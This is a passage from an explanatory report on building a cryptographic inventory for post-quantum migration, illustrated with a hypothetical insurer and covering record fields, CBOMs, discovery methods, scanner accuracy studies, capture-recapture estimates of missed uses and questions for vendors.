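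A company could copy this with fewer people. The insurer might appoint one inventory lead who reports to the CIO and can demand an answer about any system by a fixed date. Blank entries would go to the executive committee, listed under the system owner's name. None of the surveys compares results under different leaders, so there is little basis for insisting that the CTO or the CISO lead the inventory. The lead's authority over other departments probably matters more than the job title.

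An organization can't outsource all of this responsibility, though 62% of IBM's respondents believed vendors would handle the transition. A vendor can change its own product, but it does not know how long the insurer must keep a medical claim secret or which other applications depend on the product.

### Time, staff and money

Published estimates of how long an inventory takes range from hours to years. KPMG allows one to two years for "discovery and planning" but gives no basis for the figure. The government schedule in Vought's memo sets aside 2026 and 2027 for a first phase that includes training, risk assessment and planning as well as the inventory. Those dates are not a measurement of how long the work takes.

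IBM says that manual discovery can take months, but that its CIO's office used an IBM product to scan 47.6 million lines of code in 5,815 repositories in "just a few hours". The scan found 2,499 cryptographic assets and 3,943 issues to fix. That speed is plausible, but the hours don't include installing the tool, checking its findings or fixing anything. At half an hour each, reviewing the 3,943 issues would take one person about 1,970 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. The scan also covered only source code that IBM holds. The insurer could scan its 160 in-house applications this way, but not the other 240.

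None of KPMG, IBM or Vought estimates the cost of an inventory, though Vought requires each agency to estimate the money and staff its own migration needs. According to Woollacott, 83% of Sectigo's respondents have a budget for quantum readiness over the next year, but this figure does not show whether the budgets are large enough. In Axiad's survey, 42% named competing security priorities as a leading obstacle and 36% named budget. Staff may be as scarce as money, since IBM's respondents reported having only about two-thirds of the cryptographic expertise they needed.

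A company can make its own rough estimate. Suppose the insurer allows two working days for each in-house application and one day for each vendor-controlled system, mostly to write to the vendor and chase the reply. The total is 320 plus 240, or 560 days, which would take three people working 220 days a year about ten months. These rates are guesses, and doubling the in-house rate to four days would raise the total to 880 days. The insurer should therefore time its work on the first 20 systems and redo the calculation before asking for a full budget.

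### What one record must hold

The NSA's inventory step, as Garrett quotes it, focuses on algorithms. A list of algorithms shows where the weak ones are, but not who can replace them or how much a delay would matter. A useful record needs eleven fields: the system, its owner, its location, its purpose, the algorithm and key size, the library and version, the certificate's expiry date, how long the data must stay secret, who can change the cryptography, the discovery method, and the date of the last check.

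Each record should describe one use of cryptography rather than one application. The insurer's claims portal needs several records, including these three. All the details are invented.

| Field | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Claims portal | Claims portal | Claims portal |
| Owner | Head of claims systems | Head of claims systems | Head of claims systems |
| Location | Load balancer, customer-facing connection | Load balancer, customer-facing certificate | Cloud key management service |
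| Purpose | Key establishment | Signature (proves the server's identity) | Storage (encrypts the database key) |
| Algorithm and key size | X25519 preferred, P-256 accepted, no ML-KEM | RSA-2048 | RSA-2048, protecting an AES-128 key |
| Library and version | Appliance firmware 7.2; library unknown | Appliance firmware 7.2; library unknown | Unknown; provider has not disclosed it |
| Certificate expiry | Not applicable | 14 February 2027 | Not applicable |
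| Data must stay secret for | 20 years | Not applicable | 20 years |
| Who can change it | Network team, after a firmware update from the manufacturer | Web team, at renewal; ML-DSA also needs support from browsers and the certificate authority | Database team, if the provider offers a replacement |
| How found | Test connection | Test connection | Service settings and interview with database team |
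| Last checked | 4 December 2026 | 4 December 2026 | 3 December 2026 |

A single row for the whole portal would hide most of this. Records 1 and 3 describe data already exposed to harvesting. Record 2 also uses a quantum-vulnerable algorithm, but its certificate protects no secrets and expires in ten weeks. A search for "RSA-2048" would return records 2 and 3 without showing that difference.

No scanner can determine the secrecy period, so the insurer has to ask the people who know the legal and business reasons for keeping the data, in this case the claims and legal departments. The period is likely to be long. In IBM's survey, 68% of organisations expected their data to stay valuable for 10 to 20 years, and only 10% expected five years or less.

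The inventory records how each entry was found so that readers can judge how far to trust it. A test connection shows what the load balancer accepted from one client on one day, while an interview records what the database team believes, which may be out of date. Somebody has to repeat the checks because the systems keep changing. Ropponen told PQShield that when a large organisation looks at its inventory again two weeks later, "it's showing different data".

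The inventory should always record "unknown" separately from "none". If the insurer leaves the algorithm field empty both for systems without public-key cryptography and for systems nobody has examined, the unexamined ones will look safe. Vought encourages agencies to treat public-key algorithms that nobody can classify as quantum-vulnerable until someone shows otherwise, and the same rule would suit a company.

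### Bills of materials for software and cryptography

A company with thousands of these records will want software to fill in as many fields as possible. Much of the information can come from a software bill of materials (SBOM), which the NSA (2026) describes as a nested inventory or "list of ingredients". It lists the components in a program, the components inside those, and so on. An SBOM for the insurer's claims application could reveal the copy of OpenSSL included in a package for reading forms.

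The current US baseline for these files is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which replaced guidance from 2021 when it came out on 29 July 2026, four months before the December call. The NSA, the FBI and 15 foreign agencies helped write it. ExecutiveGov reports that it adds ten data fields, including one for the SBOM producer's signature, and that it applies to open-source code, AI systems and hosted software. Covering hosted software helps the insurer, which has no copy of its payroll supplier's program to inspect.

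Even a good SBOM may show only that a program contains OpenSSL, while a CBOM adds the cryptography. In CycloneDX, an open format that has supported CBOMs since 2024, each algorithm, certificate, protocol and key can have its own entry, with details such as the elliptic curve or key size. The file links these entries to the software components, and can distinguish an algorithm that a library provides from one that an application depends on. The insurer's CBOM could therefore show that its copy of OpenSSL offers both P-256 and ML-KEM, while the claims application uses only P-256.

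A CBOM describes keys but should never contain a private key. It still needs protection, since it would show an attacker which of the insurer's connections are weakest.

Vought wants agencies to combine the results of SBOM analysis, code tests and network scans in one central CBOM. These methods can fill in algorithms, library versions and certificate dates automatically, but people usually have to record who owns the system, how long its data must stay secret and who can make changes. The insurer could keep those three fields in its existing asset register and link them to the CBOM with a shared system identifier, so that it doesn't have to maintain two lists of owners.

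IBM also has a commercial stake here. Ropponen's *How IBM's Quantum Safe Migration Orchestrator coordinates quantum safe migration* credits IBM's researchers with leading work on the CBOM standard, and IBM sells a scanner that produces CBOMs. But the format is open, so a company can ask for a CBOM without buying anything from IBM.

### A full CBOM or a short list

Some practitioners think companies put too much effort into detailed inventories. Katsigianni (2025), in *A structured approach to the quantum safe transformation*, a talk for IBM, argued that these inventories take a lot of initial effort and often don't help with planning because the findings lack context. In the PQShield interview, Ropponen calls the result "inventory paralysis", where a company with tens of thousands of connected systems waits for a complete picture that it can never have. Both work for a company that sells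 help with planning, but IBM also sells the tools that produce detailed inventories, so the advice is not purely self-serving.

IBM's own survey makes detailed inventories look slightly more useful. It found that 30% of organisations have taken an inventory and 24% apply the findings to other projects, a gap IBM treats as a missed opportunity. If both figures are shares of all respondents, about four in five organisations with an inventory are getting some use out of it.

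A short list of critical systems is quick to make and easy for managers to understand, but it depends on people already knowing which systems are critical. The insurer might leave out its internal certificate authority because no customer ever sees it, though dozens of applications would fail or become open to impersonation if somebody forged its certificates. A short list also won't show everywhere the insurer uses a particular curve, which everybody will want to know if the agencies disclose that the curve is weak.

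The detail required for each system should depend on how much work it takes to collect. For in-house code that the insurer already keeps in a repository, a tool can produce a CBOM each time developers build the program, so each additional application takes little work once the tool is running. For a vendor-controlled system, someone may have to send several emails to identify one algorithm.

The insurer could start with a short record for each of its 400 applications, listing only who owns the system, who can change its cryptography, whether it is reachable from the internet and how long its data must stay secret. If each record takes an hour, three people could finish in about three and a half weeks. The insurer would then complete all eleven fields for the 40 systems it considers most critical and generate CBOMs automatically for in-house code. The short records make it much harder to forget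 a system altogether, and the company can start migrating the critical ones without waiting for the rest.

### Recording the new algorithms too

If the inventory records PQC as well as quantum-vulnerable cryptography, and keeps each system's entry after migration, the insurer will have a record of where it uses ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Without that record, it would have to repeat the whole search if researchers later found a serious weakness in either.

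Nothing public suggests that this has happened, and Valsorda considers both algorithms sound. But while the affected algorithms remain undisclosed, an inventory that covers only the suspected ones relies on guesswork. Anthropic's lattice research is another reason for long-term caution. Vought's memo, written months earlier, allowed that new attacks might lead NIST to recommend different versions of its post-quantum algorithms.

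Otto reports that the NSA's advisory puts as much weight on being able to replace cryptography as on its strength, because systems bought today may rely on the same algorithms for years. Hurst similarly wants organisations to be able to change algorithms again without an outage. An organisation can't do that quickly if it stops updating its inventory after the first migration.

Entries for post-quantum algorithms need the same precision as those for older ones. "Post-quantum" and "ML-KEM" are both too vague. A record should give the version, such as ML-KEM-768 or ML-KEM-1024, and state whether the connection combines it with an elliptic curve. If P-256 turned out to be weak, the insurer could fix the connections that use it alone before its hybrids of P-256 and ML-KEM-768. Those hybrids would depend entirely on P-256 if the weakness were in ML-KEM-768 instead. The record should also include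 the library version, because a programming mistake in one library's ML-KEM code would affect only the systems that use that library.

The insurer should record symmetric ciphers and hash functions whenever the same test reveals them. The log entry that shows the load balancer's key establishment also shows AES-128 and SHA-256, so recording them takes almost no extra work. They don't need replacing now, and the insurer should not spend extra days looking for them while it still has vendor-controlled systems that nobody has examined.

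## Searching networks, code and machines, and measuring what the search misses

Cryptography leaves traces in network traffic, certificates, source code, compiled programs, files on disk, running programs and cloud service records. Each search method covers only one or two of these places, so even a better version of the same tool would leave gaps. For example, recording network traffic cannot find an encryption routine in a program that sends nothing over the network. The insurer needs several methods to fill in its inventory, and a rough estimate of how much all of them missed.

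| Method | What it reveals | What it cannot reveal | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive traffic capture | The key establishment that two systems actually used, for clients as well as servers | Services that were silent during the capture; options a server accepts but did not use; certificates in TLS 1.3; encryption applied before sending | A copy of the traffic from switches and cloud networks |
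| Active probing of TLS and SSH | Every option a server accepts, and its certificate | Programs that only make outgoing connections; how often anybody uses a weak option | A network route to each service, and its owner's permission |
| Certificate logs and stores | Key type, key size, issuer and expiry date | Key establishment; whether a logged certificate is in use | None for public logs; administrator access for internal authorities and stores |
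| Source-code analysis | The algorithm, its purpose and the line that calls it | Values that the program receives only when it runs; libraries outside the scan | The source code, and a tool that supports its language |
| Analysis of compiled programs | Cryptographic functions in programs without source code | Whether the program ever uses them; heavily disguised code | The program file, and a licence that permits the analysis |
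| Scanning of hosts and configuration files | Libraries, key files and written settings | Defaults that no file mentions; the contents of locked key files | Administrator rights on each machine |
| Monitoring of running programs | The algorithms and key sizes that programs really call | Functions that don't run during the monitoring; programs that bypass the monitored library | Administrator rights, and a check that monitoring doesn't slow the system |
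| Cloud key-service records | Each key's type and permitted use, and which application used it | Encryption that happens outside the service; the provider's internal systems | Permission to read the records of every cloud account and region |

### Network traffic and test connections

Passive capture means copying traffic as it passes and reading the unencrypted part of each connection. *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues, 2023) describes three places a company can do this. A network switch copies office traffic to a recording machine, the cloud network does the same for hosted servers, and laptops outside the office save their traffic to a file and upload it later. The guide, NIST SP 1800-38B, is a preliminary draft from December 2023, three years before the call.

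In TLS, the browser's first message lists the key-establishment methods it supports and usually includes the name of the requested site. The server's reply states which method it has chosen. Anyone recording the connection can normally read both messages. In TLS 1.2 they can also read the server's certificate, but TLS 1.3 encrypts it. A recording of a TLS 1.3 connection therefore shows how the two sides agreed on a key but not how the server proved its identity. As the insurer moves its services to TLS 1.3, the NSA's second step, it will learn less about signatures from recordings.

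Capture also depends on timing. If the insurer records traffic for one week in December, it will miss a program that sends figures to a regulator every March.

In active probing, a scanner makes its own connections, so it doesn't have to wait for traffic. An SSH server sends a readable list of the algorithms it supports at the start of every connection. A TLS server reveals only its choice, so the scanner has to connect repeatedly and offer one option each time. If the claims portal accepts a connection that offers only P-256, it supports P-256, even if it normally chooses another option. The scanner must repeat this for certificates, since one server can hold both an RSA and an elliptic-curve certificate and present whichever suits the client.

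Probing finds servers but not clients. When the insurer's payment program connects to a bank, the program is the client and has no open service for a scanner to test. Traffic capture would record that connection. Scanning can also disturb fragile equipment, which is one reason to get the owner's permission beforehand.

The insurer can find some vulnerable cryptography without a scanner. OpenSSH 10.1 warns users when a connection relies on cryptography that is not safe against quantum computers, according to NIST's FAQ. The insurer could ask its administrators to report those warnings.

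### Certificates and cloud keys

Certificate authorities that browsers trust record almost all the certificates they issue in public logs, which anyone can search by domain name. The insurer may find a test site there that its staff had forgotten. The logs would list the certificates that the web team buys, but not those that the Windows team issues for internal machines. For those, the inventory lead needs the internal authority's database. Only a search of the machine itself will find certificates that a developer made and signed there.

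A certificate in a log may have expired or never been used. In modern TLS, certificates cover only signatures, so a list of them leaves out key establishment, the part exposed to harvesting.

Cloud key services keep a list of keys, with each key's type, size and permitted purpose, and an activity log that shows which application requested the use of a key and when. The insurer could learn from the log that its claims database calls the service every hour to unwrap an AES key with RSA-2048.

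The log records only requests made to the service. Once the database has its AES key, it encrypts claims by itself, and the log doesn't show that encryption. An application that downloads an RSA public key can also encrypt files with it anywhere, and the log will show only the later requests to decrypt them. Large companies often have dozens of cloud accounts, so a search of the main one may miss keys that a small team created in another.

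### Source code and compiled programs

The simplest code scanners search for words such as "RSA". They are quick and work in almost any language, but they also find the word in comments and error messages. A better scanner parses the code, which means it works out the structure of each statement, so it can tell a call to an RSA function from a comment about RSA.

Even a parser often misses the key size. Suppose an insurer's developer writes a function called "protect" that encrypts data with RSA, using a key size set by whichever part of the program calls it. The claims module calls it with 2,048 bits and the archive module with 3,072. A parser would find one use of RSA with no key size. *Cryptoscope* (Moffie, Boehm and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM scanner that starts from the statement that completes the encryption and works backwards through everything that affects it. It would trace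 the two calls separately and report two uses of RSA with their key sizes.

Tracing cannot reveal a key size that the program reads from a database while running. Code analysis also covers only the code given to the tool. Cryptoscope, for example, did not analyse the libraries that an application depends on, because this would have taken longer.

For compiled programs, a tool can look for the names of known cryptographic functions or for fixed values such as those that define P-256. Names are easier to look for, but they may disappear when a programmer builds a library's code directly into the program. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (Hirsch, Raab and colleagues, 2026) criticises one earlier tool for missing such libraries entirely. The fixed values may remain, though RSA code contains fewer of them than elliptic-curve code does. More elaborate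 tools compare the flow of data through a program with the typical structure of a cipher. This method can find even a secret, home-made algorithm, but it takes expert work to set up.

Finding a function in a compiled program doesn't show that the program ever uses it, but this method is useful for old systems without source code and for vendor products.

### Machines and running programs

A host scanner searches a machine's disk for cryptographic libraries, certificates and keystores (files that hold keys). Newhouse and colleagues suggest installing it with the company's existing software distribution tool. They warn that passwords on some key files may reduce what the scanner can report. The insurer should record a locked keystore as "unknown".

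Configuration files show which algorithms an administrator has allowed, but many don't specify curves, which leaves the choice to the library. The same file can then allow different curves on two servers with different versions of OpenSSL. Host scanners also miss appliances such as the insurer's load balancer, because customers usually can't install software on them.

Monitoring a running program shows whether it uses cryptography, which a disk scan can't show. The tool records each call to a cryptographic library, with the algorithm and often the key size. On IBM mainframes, the operating system can do this. In the test plan by Newhouse and colleagues, staff turn on usage tracking, run the application and collect the records. Another mainframe feature logs each protected network connection with the user and the job that opened it. Ordinary traffic capture doesn't identify the user or job,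 so somebody has to work out which program opened the connection.

Monitoring only covers what happens while it is on. A year-end job in the insurer's accounts system may use an old RSA key for ten minutes every January, and monitoring at any other time will miss it. A tool that watches the operating system's copy of a library will also miss a program that has its own built-in copy.

### What one handshake leaves out

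Suppose the insurer records a customer's connection to the claims portal. The browser offers an X25519/ML-KEM-768 hybrid, plain X25519, and P-256, and the load balancer chooses plain X25519. The record shows that the session is open to harvesting, and that the customer's browser was ready for ML-KEM but the insurer's equipment was not. Counting such offers over a week would show how many customers could use ML-KEM as soon as the insurer enabled it.

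The recording has to include the handshake messages. If the load balancer's log keeps only the cipher suite name, a TLS 1.3 connection appears as a name like "TLS_AES_128_GCM_SHA256", which identifies neither the key establishment method nor the signature algorithm. TLS 1.2 names usually include both. Someone searching the logs for "ECDHE" or "RSA" would find the TLS 1.2 connections and wrongly conclude that the TLS 1.3 connections had no vulnerable cryptography.

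Even the full handshake doesn't identify the library that performed the key exchange. To learn which one the load balancer uses, the insurer would have to ask the manufacturer or analyse the firmware.

The handshake also doesn't show what else the load balancer would have accepted. It selected X25519 for this browser, but a repair shop's old software might offer only P-256, the curve that some specialists suspect is already weak. A probe that offers only P-256 shows in a few seconds whether the load balancer accepts it.

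The third omission is the hardest to notice. Suppose a hospital encrypts a medical report with the insurer's RSA public key and uploads it through the portal. TLS encrypts the file again in transit, so neither capture nor probing reveals the RSA encryption. If the insurer later enables ML-KEM on the load balancer, every network test will show the portal as fixed. The same file might still go to an outside medical reviewer by email, protected only by RSA. The insurer could find this use of RSA by analysing the code of the program that decrypts the reports, monitoring the program as it runs, or asking the claims staff how hospitals send documents.

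### How well the tools have done in tests

NIST's migration project has the broadest published test plan but gives no accuracy figures. Newhouse and colleagues set out eight tests for ordinary systems and six for an IBM mainframe. In most, they plant known cryptography, run a tool and check whether the tool reports it. For one test, they replay recorded TLS 1.2 traffic through a laboratory network. For others, they put keystores on Windows and Linux machines, scan a Windows computer with programs such as Chrome and Slack, or analyse code that calls RSA and elliptic-curve functions.

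The plan states what each tool should find, but the draft doesn't give the number of items any tool missed or falsely reported. The plan was meant to establish basic capabilities, and many of its test cases are easy. For example, TLS 1.2 leaves certificates readable, and the team made its keystores with standard programs. Several companies that sell discovery tools took part in the project. A vendor can cite its participation as evidence that its product was in NIST's laboratory, but this doesn't show that the product finds most of a company's cryptography.

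#### Tests of code scanners

The figures for code scanners are more exact. They measure precision, the share of a tool's findings that are genuine, and recall, the share of genuine uses that the tool finds.

Näther and Hirsch (2026), in *Hidden Ciphers and Where to Find Them*, built a scanner called Crypsy and tested it on files with 197 known cryptographic items. Crypsy reported 150 items, of which 130 were correct, for a precision of 87% and a recall of 66%. Of the 67 misses, 43 were due to differences in counting. For example, Crypsy recorded an encryption object once, while the answer key listed each operation on it. Excluding these 43 raises recall to 84%. The higher figure is fairer for planning a migration, because a developer who changes the object usually changes all its operations. The other 24 misses were real detection failures, including entire files that the scanner missed.

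Näther and Hirsch also ran Crypsy on ten services that they operate themselves. It scanned 57,610 files in under six minutes and found 370 items, 52 of which needed post-quantum replacements. A manual review found no false detections among the 370, though 43 came from test files. Crypsy also found everything on a list that Näther and Hirsch had compiled by hand, but they knew the list was incomplete, so that result doesn't show how many items both they and the scanner missed.

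They compared Crypsy with CBOMkit, an open-source tool that produces CBOMs. In Go code, Crypsy found 62 of 70 uses and CBOMkit found 38, partly because CBOMkit's stated coverage excludes some of the libraries in the test. Of the 55 uses within that coverage, CBOMkit found 36 and Crypsy found 50, though Crypsy also produced more false findings (15 against 9). A company could easily take CBOMkit's output as complete when it was missing about a third of the uses it should have caught.

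IBM got better results from Cryptoscope. Moffie and colleagues tested it on seven open-source Java projects with 97 known uses of cryptography. It matched 89 fully (92%), got some details wrong in six, missed two and raised two false alarms. But they compiled the list of known uses by first looking for files that import standard Java cryptographic packages. That search would probably have missed a file with a home-made cipher, and Cryptoscope doesn't detect home-made ciphers either. The 92% therefore applies to ordinary uses of well-known libraries.

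Speed is less of a problem. Cryptoscope scanned about 1,650 lines per second on average on one desktop computer. If the insurer's 160 in-house applications contain 200,000 lines each, or 32 million in total, the scan would take about five and a half hours at that rate, not counting the time to check the findings.

#### Language models

Some newer tools use language models to judge what a scanner has found. In *Quantum-Safe Code Auditing*, Shaw (2026) combined a search for 15 text patterns with a Claude model that read the surrounding code. The tool produced 5,775 findings on five open-source libraries, and Shaw checked a sample of 602 by hand. Only 298 (49.5%) were genuine. Of the rest, 188 were in test code, which Shaw attributes to a gap in the settings for excluding test folders. The published precision of 72% leaves out those 188.

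Shaw also reports 100% recall, but the sample contained only what the pattern search had found, so it could not include any misses. A company that bought a similar product because of such a figure would have no evidence about what the product overlooks. The tool also treats AES-128 as vulnerable, which NIST does not, so some of the findings counted as genuine need no replacement.

Hirsch and colleagues used language models to identify software packages related to cryptography. They gave five small, locally run models the name, description and direct dependencies of about 65,000 Fedora Linux packages. A package counted as relevant if at least three models classified it that way. The researchers then labelled 390 packages by hand. At first, the majority vote found 70% of the relevant ones. After the researchers rewrote each model's instructions, it found 95%, and 78% of the packages it selected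 were relevant.

They improved the instructions using the same 390 packages, so the 95% recall is probably too high. When they chose the best three models on part of the sample and tested them on the rest, recall fell to 86%. The sample also took equal numbers of packages from each level of agreement among the models, although the models rejected the great majority of all packages. Even a small error rate among those rejected packages would mean many misses.

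The five models agreed so often that Hirsch and colleagues estimated their votes were worth about 1.6 independent votes. That figure probably overstates how redundant the models are. The calculation treats all agreement as overlap, even when the models agreed because they were right, so five perfect models would count as one. But models with similar training data may well make the same mistakes, and adding a sixth like them would not correct those mistakes.

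These results are a poor guide to the best models now on sale. Moffie and colleagues found GPT-4o unreliable for labelling cryptography in code, but that model is two years out of date, and the Fedora models were already small when the researchers chose them. A current model might do much better, and the insurer can check with a small test on an application that staff have already examined by hand.

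#### How far to trust the figures

There is little independent evidence about these tools. In all three tests of code scanners, the people who built the tool also built or checked the answer key. Moffie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no standard benchmark for this task existed. The tests cover Java, Go, Ruby, Python and JavaScript, but none includes an accuracy figure for COBOL, which many old insurance systems are written in. They also include no miss rates for traffic capture, probing, host scanning or cloud records.

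The insurer can fill part of this gap by copying NIST's approach. Before buying a scanner, it could plant 50 known uses of cryptography in copies of its own applications, some deliberately hard to detect, and see how many the tool reports. If the tool finds 40, its recall on that test is 80%. Real code is usually messier than planted examples, so the insurer should treat that figure as an upper limit.

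### Estimating what remains unfound

A company can also estimate what its searches missed by comparing the results of two of them. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, then count how many in the next catch have marks.

Suppose the insurer analyses the source code of its 160 in-house applications and finds 600 uses of public-key cryptography. It then scans the machines that run them and finds 400. It matches the two lists and finds 240 uses in both, so it knows of 600 + 400 − 240 = 760 different uses.

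Host scanning found 240 of the 600 uses that code analysis had already found, or 40%. If the two methods are independent, meaning that being on one list makes a use neither more nor less likely to be on the other, host scanning should have found 40% of all the uses. Its 400 findings are then 40% of the total, which makes the total about 1,000:

600 × 400 / 240 = 1,000

About 240 uses would remain unfound, which matches the number on both lists only by coincidence. Chance alone could put the estimated total anywhere between about 930 and 1,060, but assuming independence can cause a much larger error.

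#### Why the real total may be higher

The two methods are unlikely to be independent, because some uses are easy for both to find. A standard RSA call in a well-maintained Java application will probably appear in a code scan, and the matching keystore will probably be in the usual folder on the server. Both methods may miss a home-made routine in a forgotten program. The table uses invented figures to show how this could mislead the insurer. Code analysis finds 90% of the easy uses and 15% of the hard ones, while host scanning finds 60% and 10%.

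| | Actual uses | Found by code analysis | Found by host scanning | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | 400 | 360 | 240 | 216 |
| Hard to find | 1,600 | 240 | 160 | 24 |
| Total | 2,000 | 600 | 400 | 240 |

The bottom row matches the insurer's observed counts, but the real total is 2,000 rather than 1,000. The easy uses appear on both lists so often that host scanning looks more thorough than it is. The insurer would think it had found 76% of its cryptography when it had found 38%.

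Some uses may be impossible for either method to find, such as those in a program whose source code is missing and whose server does not accept a scanner. These uses affect none of the three counts, so the formula leaves them out. It also leaves out the 240 applications that vendors control, because the insurer does not have their source code.

#### Errors in the other direction

The estimate can also be too high. If code analysis mostly finds function calls and host scanning mostly finds certificates, their lists will overlap little even when both searches are thorough. The insurer should compare only the kinds of use that both methods could have found.

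Poor matching has a similar effect. Newhouse and colleagues point out that one tool may report "host.example.com:443" and another "host.example.com" for the same system. If the insurer failed to match 40 such pairs, it would find 200 uses that appear on both lists instead of 240, and would estimate a total of 1,200.

False alarms also inflate the estimated total. Suppose a quarter of the 600 code findings are false alarms, and none of them appears in the host scan. That leaves 450 real uses, and the estimate drops to 450 × 400 / 240 = 750. Given the false-alarm rates in Shaw's test, the insurer should check a sample of its findings before estimating the total.

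#### A manual check

To test the estimate, the insurer could choose ten of its in-house applications at random and have experienced staff read the code and settings, watch the programs run and interview the owners. Suppose they find 75 uses, of which the inventory already had 50. The inventory would contain about two-thirds of the total, which suggests 760 × 75 / 50 = 1,140 uses.

Ten applications are a small sample, so one unusual program could change the result a lot. But people who can ask a colleague how a program works miss different things than a scanner does. The insurer could reasonably tell its managers that it knows of 760 uses in its in-house applications and that the real number is probably well over 1,000, which is more honest than calling the inventory "76% complete".

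### Switching off an algorithm to see what fails

Some dependencies become obvious only when something stops working. Eight days before the December call, Kerner (2026) warned in *Post-quantum migration exposes what CIOs can’t see or change* that discovery tools can miss critical dependencies, and recommended practical migration tests.

The insurer could start with a test copy of the claims portal and the systems connected to it. Staff first run all their usual checks before changing anything, to see which already fail. They then set the load balancer to refuse key exchange that uses X25519 or P-256 alone, leaving only the hybrid with ML-KEM, and run the checks again. If the repair shops' upload program now fails, along with a monitoring script that nobody had listed, staff restore the old setting to confirm that both recover, then add them to the inventory.

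The checks need to include rare events. Staff should run the month-end and year-end jobs, renew a certificate, switch to the backup data centre and restore an old backup. If they disable RSA decryption and a backup from 2019 will not open, they have found a key that a search of current traffic would have missed.

A program that keeps working may not have passed the test. It might use its own cryptographic library and ignore the operating system's settings, or it might respond to the failure by sending data unencrypted. The insurer should therefore record traffic during the test. Any program that still connects using P-256 alone, or without encryption, has not passed.

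Two systems can also work with each other and still implement the new cryptography incorrectly. *Can Coding Agents Migrate to Post-Quantum Cryptography?* (2025) tested AI coding agents on 160 migrations and checked the results against an independent program. Twelve of the patches passed their local checks but failed the external requirements. If the insurer's developers write both ends of a connection, they should test each end against software that someone else wrote.

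A test environment rarely includes the repair shops' and hospitals' real machines. Before changing the live portal, the insurer can search recorded handshakes for clients that never offer ML-KEM and contact their owners. It could then refuse the old methods for one announced hour at a quiet time, with staff ready to reverse the change. This would test the partners' real machines, but it could also stop somebody from filing a claim, so it should come after the other tests.

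### Repeating the search

The insurer has to repeat its searches because its systems keep changing. How often it repeats each search depends on how fast the systems or code being searched change and how much the search costs. Newhouse and colleagues describe scanning code automatically whenever a developer proposes a change, which lets a reviewer stop new RSA code before it goes into use. The insurer might also probe its public services every night, scan its machines every week and capture traffic again at month-end, quarter-end and year-end, when different jobs run.

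The useful result is the list of differences. If the count of known uses rises from 760 to 790 in a month, that could mean 30 new uses, or 80 new ones and 50 that have disappeared. A use may disappear because it was migrated, because a server was switched off during the scan, or because somebody changed a password and locked the scanner out. Staff should find out the reason before they delete the record.

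A scanner update can also produce differences. If the new version recognises more libraries, the count will rise even though nothing in the company has changed. The insurer can separate the effect of the update from real changes by running both versions on the same copy of the code. The extra findings are uses of cryptography that were already there, and they give a rough idea of what the old version missed.

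Repeating a search with the same tool will not reveal what that tool cannot detect. If Cryptoscope misses a home-made cipher in December, it will miss it again in January, and a stable count could give the insurer false confidence. Some of the repeat searches should therefore use a different method, such as monitoring programs as they run where staff have so far examined only the code.

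## Getting answers from vendors about systems the customer cannot change

The insurer can test some of the cryptography in its 240 vendor-controlled applications from outside, but it has to ask the vendors about the rest. The kind of product determines how much the insurer can find out or change while it waits.

### What the customer controls

| | Software on the customer's servers | Hosted service | Sealed appliance |
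|---|---|---|---|
| The customer can observe | Connections, files, settings and calls to shared libraries | The connection from outside, and any settings the provider displays | Connections, and whatever the management screen shows |
| The customer can configure | TLS settings and certificates, if the product allows it | Sign-in options and sometimes the minimum TLS version | The options in the manufacturer's menus |
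| The customer can replace | The operating system's libraries, but not copies inside the program | Only its own end of the connection | Certificates, and the firmware when the manufacturer issues a new version |

Companies can easily overestimate their control over software on their own servers. Suppose the insurer runs a vendor's policy-printing program on Linux and updates the operating system's copy of OpenSSL to a version that supports ML-KEM. If the program uses that copy, it may start offering ML-KEM after a restart. But the vendor may have built a separate copy into the program. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) points out that updating the host then has no effect on the program, and the customer needs a new build from the vendor. Testing a connection before and after the update would show the insurer which copy the program uses.

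The provider of a hosted service can move every customer to ML-KEM overnight, but a probe would not show whether it had also upgraded its backups. The insurer's own browsers and file-transfer programs must support ML-KEM too, or the connection will fall back to elliptic curves.

An appliance has at least two layers to ask about. New firmware can add ML-KEM to a load balancer's TLS connections, but it may not be able to change the device's root of trust. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. The best time to ask about an appliance is therefore before buying it.

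### The Australian questions

The most useful public list of questions for vendors is *Post-quantum questions to ask your vendors* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate, a signals intelligence and cyber security agency, first published on 16 July. CISA and the NSA co-authored the current web version. *Guidance on Quantum Questions for Vendors* (gHale, 2026) reported the joint release on 5 November, four weeks before the December call.

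The guide has 31 questions in five phases:

- **Locate** (eight questions) covers where the product uses cryptography, including in firmware and third-party components.
- **Assess** (six) covers which customer data depends on quantum-vulnerable methods and how long that data must last.
- **Triage** (five) covers release dates, hardware that needs replacing and who at the vendor is responsible.
- **Implement** (six) covers which algorithms the vendor will support, whether they are ready for live use and how customers switch them on.
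- **Communicate and educate** (six) covers notices, instructions, staff training and the removal of old methods.

Each question comes with the reason for asking it and a description of a good answer. Questions on five subjects are especially useful for identifying informed vendors.

The insurer should ask the vendor for a cryptography bill of materials (CBOM) that is kept up to date and includes third-party components. It should check that the CBOM describes the version it runs, since the vendor may have produced one only for its newest release.

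Ideally, the vendor will answer that its product has no hard-coded or hardware-bound cryptography. Otherwise, it should name the affected components and say whether a patch, a firmware upgrade or a new device will fix them. If an appliance manufacturer simply answers "none", the insurer should ask what checks the firmware when the device starts.

On firmware signing, the guide asks how the device verifies its firmware and whether the vendor can update that check to use post-quantum signatures. A vendor that replies "We use Secure Boot" has answered only the first question. A good answer to the second includes either evidence that the update works without new hardware or a roadmap for supporting the new signatures.

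**Versioned release dates.** The Australian Signals Directorate asks which products will be ready early enough for customers to finish their rollout before the end of 2030. A vendor that promises support "by 2030" may therefore deliver it too late. If the insurer needs nine months for testing and installation, a release in June 2030 would push completion into 2031.

The vendor should confirm that the standard licence includes PQC. The insurer should also ask whether it needs a paid upgrade or a new device to get the version with PQC, because the vendor could truthfully say there is "no extra licence fee" even if the insurer has to buy one of these.

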